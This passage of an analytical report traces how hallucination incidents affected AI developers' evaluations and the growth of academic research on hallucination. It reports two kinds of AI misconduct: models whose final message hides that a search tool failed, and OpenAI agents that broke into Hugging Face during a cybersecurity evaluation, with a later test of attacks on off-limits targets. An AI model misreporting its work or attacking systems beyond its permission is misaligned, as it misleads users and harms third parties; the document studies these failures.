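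OpenAI changed the test again with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The section on hallucinations in OpenAI's card gives no results for PersonQA or SimpleQA. Instead, OpenAI removed identifying details from ChatGPT conversations in which users of its earlier models had flagged a factual error, and ran the new model on them. It counted how many answers contained any error and how many repeated the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the fastest settings, and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. OpenAI warned that the error rates would be much higher than in everyday use because it had picked conversations prone to hallucination.

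This test is closer than any earlier one to the failures the public saw, because every case in it is a mistake that a real user flagged. But users flag only what they notice, so the cases ChatGPT invented for Schwartz would not have entered the set in March 2023, when he still believed they were real. The selection may also favour the newer model. If two models each get 5% of questions wrong and their errors are unrelated, then on a test made up only of the older model's errors, the older model will fail almost every time if it repeats its mistakes, while the newer one will fail about 5% of the time. OpenAI says the flags came from users of its "prior models". If few of them came from users of GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison between Sol and Astra is fairer.

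Another test in the Astra card closely resembles the case of Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT accused of embezzlement after failing to open a link. The model is given a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool does not work. The model fails the test if its final message does not acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI put the test in a section on deceiving users, not the one on hallucinations, and did not connect it with Walters.

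### Abstention at Anthropic and single scores at Google

Anthropic tends to report false statements as a question of honesty. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) lists honesty assessments among the model's safety evaluations. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described hallucination as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model from 2026, gives the model's results on a set of factual questions in many languages. Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of wrong answers among the models compared, at 12.1%, and replied that it was unsure 55.2% of the time. If the remaining replies were all correct, it answered about 33% of the questions correctly, and about 27% of the answers it gave were wrong.

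The digest describes this as well calibrated, but a model could also get a low rate of wrong answers by declining questions at random. The claim needs evidence that Mythos Preview mostly declined the questions it would have got wrong. Even so, a model that says it is unsure more than half the time would have been much safer for someone like Schwartz than one that always supplies a case.

Anthropic also tests models on questions with a false premise. Mythos Preview responded honestly 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had redesigned this test to make it harder, so these figures cannot be compared with those in its earlier cards. Another test, MASK, measures whether pressure can make a model assert something it believes is false. A model could pass MASK and still invent court cases if it believed they were real.

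Google has continued to report a single score. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported that the model scored 72.1% on the revised version of SimpleQA, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large gain in factual recall. Gemini 2.5 Pro had hardly ever declined to answer, but the single score does not show whether Gemini 3 Pro declined the remaining questions or answered them wrongly.

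### Published tests, release decisions and incidents

A company can publish a test without letting it affect a release, and it can change a test for reasons unrelated to any scandal. For the best-documented cases, the evidence is as follows:

| Case | Published result | Effect on the release | Reason the company gave for the test or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Made-up information on closed tasks | Contributed to OpenAI's making it the default | Research on following users' intentions |
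| GPT-4, 2023 | Gain over GPT-3.5 on a private test | None stated | For the training data, users' reports of errors |
| o3 and o4-mini, 2025 | PersonQA and SimpleQA | OpenAI released them despite more errors | None that names an incident |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026, factual errors | Gain on conversations that users had flagged | None stated | Users' reports of errors |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026, exceeding its task | Attacks on off-limits targets | None stated for this test | The Hugging Face incident |

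The last row concerns a different kind of failure, but it is an example of a developer directly linking a new evaluation to an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. When it launched Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had built "a new evaluation informed by the Hugging Face incident". The test measures how often a model given a very difficult or impossible task attacks something it has no permission to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

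None of the company documents described above contains a similar statement about Galactica, the Bard advertisement, *Mata* or the false accusations against named people. Meta's Joelle Pineau and Google's spokesperson commented on their companies' errors, but neither announced a new measure of false statements.

OpenAI also treats factual errors differently from other risks when it decides what to release. In the Astra card, the company describes alignment tests that could block a model from internal use and a formal cybersecurity threshold that triggers extra safeguards. But in the section on hallucinations, it sets no maximum error rate.

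Developers' silence about the incidents of 2022 and 2023 is only weak evidence that the incidents had no effect. Companies have little reason to credit an embarrassment for an improvement, and a team may have worked harder on factuality after the telescope story without writing it down. But OpenAI did name the Hugging Face incident, which was far more embarrassing than a wrong date or an invented citation, and it has credited its users' complaints since 2023.

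## Do researchers credit the incidents?

Academic researchers have less reason than companies to keep quiet about these failures, because the mistakes were not theirs. If Galactica, the telescope answer or the invented court cases led them to measure factual errors in open-ended answers, the number of papers on hallucination should have risen afterwards, and some of those papers should mention the incidents. The number did rise, but most authors give other reasons for their work.

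### Counting papers on hallucination

Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, collected almost 250,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025. About 18,600 came from leading conferences and a journal, mostly in language processing. The rest came from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, often months before formal publication. Kostikova's team filtered the papers by keyword, had a language model rate how much each abstract discussed the limitations of language models, and sorted the 14,648 most relevant papers by topic. Hallucination made up these shares of all the papers on language models:

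| Source | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journal | 3.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | No data |
| arXiv | 1.28% | 4.14% | 4.64% | 4.40% |

The number of papers rose faster than these shares because the whole field was growing. The first row corresponds to about 40 papers in 2022, 130 in 2023 and 350 in 2024. If the number of hallucination papers had grown only as fast as the field, there would have been about 80 in 2023.

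Researchers seem to have taken up the weaknesses of language models in general, including hallucination. The arXiv share for hallucination more than tripled between 2022 and 2023, the largest rise among the 15 limitations that Kostikova and colleagues tracked there, as one would expect if the incidents had caught researchers' attention. But the share for security risks rose by 163%, and the share for problems in aligning models with human values doubled. At the conferences, hallucination rose by 62%, less than generalization, security, privacy, bias and computing cost. Computing cost rose by 83%, though from a tiny base, and no public scandal explains that rise.

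The counts also don't show whether researchers moved from checking a text against its source to checking it against facts about the world. Kostikova and colleagues sorted the conference papers using a definition of hallucination that covered both false statements and text unfaithful to its context, so a paper on inaccurate news summaries would count the same as one on invented biographies.

Park and Lee (2024), in *Literature Review of AI Hallucination Research Since the Advent of ChatGPT*, counted computer-science papers on arXiv with "hallucination" in the abstract. They found 10 in December 2022, 111 in October 2023, and 654 in total by the end of January 2024, and describe the growth as generally steady apart from a dip at the end of 2023. Steady growth fits the spreading use of chatbots better than a reaction to one scandal, though papers take different lengths of time to write, which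 would smooth out a sudden jump.

### Whether the growth began before November 2022

Neither series is enough to answer this. Park and Lee's search period begins on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they have no earlier months to compare. Kostikova and colleagues give a single share for all of 2022, and they warn that most topics had too few papers before the second quarter of 2023 for early signals to mean much.

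Researchers were studying hallucination before ChatGPT. Ji and colleagues first published their survey of that work in February 2022, but the survey's existence does not show that the later surge in research had already begun.

Searching for "hallucination" probably exaggerates the growth. Park and Lee point out that researchers worked on the same problem before large language models under names such as "factual inconsistency". The search misses some of that work, and as the word became popular it would have found more papers even if the amount of research had stayed the same.

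Small differences in the search also change the count. In autumn 2023 Maleki and colleagues searched arXiv for papers containing both "AI" and "hallucination" and found 40. Park and Lee's list from the same server must have contained roughly 200 by then. Maleki and colleagues found 483 in Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and 885 at the publisher PLOS, where they searched the body of each article.

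One review does credit public incidents. Mustaffa, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model and Hallucinations*, counted 145 publications in Scopus in 2023 and 259 in 2024, and attributed the rise partly to "high-profile cases of LLM errors". They name no case and give no evidence for the link. Their search also included titles that mentioned large language models and ChatGPT but not hallucination. None of their ten most cited titles mentions hallucination, and two are about ChatGPT's results on the US medical licensing exam. They also mistook percentages for numbers of papers, reporting that 28 of the 2023 publications were probably about hallucination when 28% was that year's share of their total.

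A better test would be to search for several names for the problem, count the matching papers month by month from about 2019, and divide each count by that month's number of papers on language models. Even that could not separate the effects of Galactica and ChatGPT, because Meta and OpenAI released them only 15 days apart.

### The reasons researchers give

Min and colleagues mention no public incident in the introduction to *FActScore*. They give two technical reasons for a new measure, that long answers mix true and false claims and that checking them by hand is slow and expensive. ChatGPT appears only as one of the systems they tested. They say they chose biographies because these contain specific, verifiable statements and let a test cover many nationalities and professions, and both famous and obscure people. The choice could look like a response to ChatGPT's false accusations against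 real people, but they don't give that as a reason.

In their October 2023 survey, Wang and colleagues come closest to crediting the incidents. They warn that a doctor, company or attorney who relied on a model such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Meta's LLaMA might come to harm. The attorney is hypothetical, but they cite the same source there that they later use for a court's order about AI in legal filings. In a section on impact, they describe the sanctioned lawyer, the law professor whom ChatGPT accused of harassment, and the Australian mayor, but not Galactica or the telescope error.

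In that section they also write that such problems have drawn the attention of "many users, developers, and researchers". This is a direct claim that the incidents influenced research, or at least that researchers noticed them. But they cite Ji and colleagues for it, apparently the survey that first appeared nine months before Galactica, so it could not have been a response to any of the three cases.

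The reasons compare as follows:

| Work | Public incidents | ChatGPT | Main reason for the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues (2023) | None in the introduction | One of the systems tested | Long answers mix true and false claims, and checking them by hand is expensive |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | The lawyer, the professor and the mayor | Part of a leap in what models know | People make decisions based on the answers |
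| Park and Lee (2024) | None of those from 2022 and 2023 | Its release greatly increased interest in hallucination | Hallucination makes people hesitate to use AI in fields such as law and journalism |
| Kostikova and colleagues (2025) | None | Its release probably helped research on limitations to expand | The literature is too large to review by hand |
| Mustaffa and colleagues (2025) | "High-profile cases", unnamed | Mostly a subject of the papers counted | The literature is scattered |

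Four of the five papers are reviews, which had to explain why a whole field was growing. People who write reviews may see researchers' motives more broadly than someone designing a single test, but they are guessing at other people's reasons.

### Why a mention proves little

Researchers write introductions to persuade reviewers and readers that a problem matters. A lawyer fined for citing invented cases is an ideal example, whether he inspired the work or the authors added him on the last day of writing. By October 2023, any survey of factual errors would have looked incomplete without his case.

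Suppose 20% of the teams in the field started their work because of an incident. Half of those teams mention an incident in their introduction, and so do 40% of the other teams, because it makes a good example. A reader who sees a mention should then raise their estimate that an incident motivated the work from 20% to only about 24%, and a reader who sees none should lower it to about 17%. Both the presence and the absence of a mention are therefore weak evidence, and Min's team may well have followed the Bard story without thinking that it belonged in a technical paper.

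Documents from before the work began, such as grant applications or project proposals, would be much better evidence. So would a plain statement from researchers that they built a test because of a particular event, like OpenAI's statement about the Hugging Face break-in.

### The causal argument, premise by premise

The claim that the incidents redirected research depends on four premises:

1. **Few researchers measured open-world factual errors before November 2022.** This is largely true, although TruthfulQA did so with short questions and DeepMind checked a small set of Sparrow's conversations. Min and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper by Lee and colleagues that tested longer text indirectly, for example by checking whether the names in it appeared in an article on the topic.
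2. **Many more did so afterwards.** This is true of the best-known benchmarks, though the publication counts cannot confirm it because they mix the two kinds of error.
3. **The researchers knew about the incidents when they chose what to measure.** This is plausible for Galactica and Bard. It fails for the invented court cases and the two earliest of the new benchmarks. The FreshQA team tested its models on 26 April 2023, a month before Schwartz admitted where his cases came from. FActScore came out in May, after its team had paid people to check biographies from three systems.
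4. **Without the incidents, the researchers would have measured something else or started later.** The argument depends on this premise, and none of the five works supplies evidence for it. Other things also changed that winter, and any of them could have had the same effect.

### ChatGPT as the common cause

The most important rival explanation is that ChatGPT exposed many people to the problem directly. It had 100 million users within about two months. According to LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, users complained after its release about plausible-sounding falsehoods, and many news outlets began to call them hallucinations. Researchers could find errors by asking ChatGPT about their own fields, without reading about them in the news.

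ChatGPT produced most of the incidents, including the invented cases in *Mata* and the invented accusations against Turley, Hood and Walters. The incidents may have prompted the research on factuality, or the use of ChatGPT may have led separately to the incidents and the research. The number of papers would have risen after November 2022 in either case, so counting papers cannot show which explanation is right.

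Separating the effect of scandal from the effect of wide use requires a system that caused a scandal but never had many users. Galactica is the closest example. It hallucinated as ChatGPT did, and Meta had disclosed the problem in the same way as OpenAI. Scientists, the people most likely to study it, were its loudest critics. Meta withdrew the demo after two days but left the models available to researchers, while OpenAI kept ChatGPT online.

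Scandal was apparently not enough to make Galactica a standard test subject. Wang and colleagues list about fifty general and specialized models that their survey covers, but they do not name Galactica. They do name Bard, the new Bing, and two open models that Galactica's developers had compared it with, OPT and BLOOM. The list ends with "and others", so they may have known of Galactica and left it out. For their human evaluation, Min and colleagues chose three commercial systems that people were using.

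This suggests that researchers studied the systems people were using rather than the ones that had caused the greatest outcry. But it is only one comparison, and ChatGPT could also hold a conversation and help with almost any task, while Galactica wrote about science. Galactica's failure may also have made some researchers quicker to look for the same fault in ChatGPT, released two weeks later, and a list of models would not show that.

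### Other explanations

Chat answers usually come without a source text, so the older methods had nothing to compare them with. Wang and colleagues say they gave little space to summarization partly because the source texts can themselves be false, and they concentrated on chatbots that answer from memory and those that search. The lack of source texts explains the form of the new tests well but their timing less well, because most of the prompts that OpenAI's business customers sent in early 2022 were already open-ended in this way.

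Researchers could respond within months because related work was already under way. Min and colleagues took the idea of scoring small units of content from a 2004 method for judging summaries. They cite work from 2018 on checking claims against Wikipedia, and several papers from 2020 onwards that split sentences into separate facts. Chatbot developers knew about the problem too. According to LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, Meta warned in July 2021 that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 was prone to "confident statements that are not true". In October 2023, Wang and colleagues still named TruthfulQA and MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, as the pivotal benchmarks for factuality, and both are older than Galactica. But this earlier work cannot explain why hallucination's share of arXiv papers on language models tripled in one year.

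The race to build AI search is harder to assess. It gave researchers new products to test. Min and colleagues tested Perplexity and found that it often copied irrelevant search results, and Wang and colleagues used Bing's chatbot as their example of a model that retrieves documents. The race probably also contributed to the mistakes in Google's and Microsoft's launch material, so it too could have caused both an incident and the research that followed. This competition is not among the reasons in the table above.

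Law is the field where the incidents are most likely to have directly influenced research. After *Mata*, Dahl and colleagues tested models on the kind of question Schwartz had asked ChatGPT. Charlotin's database of court filings could not exist without such cases, though he says the idea came from his teaching. Law also suited researchers because anyone with access to legal databases can check whether a cited decision exists.
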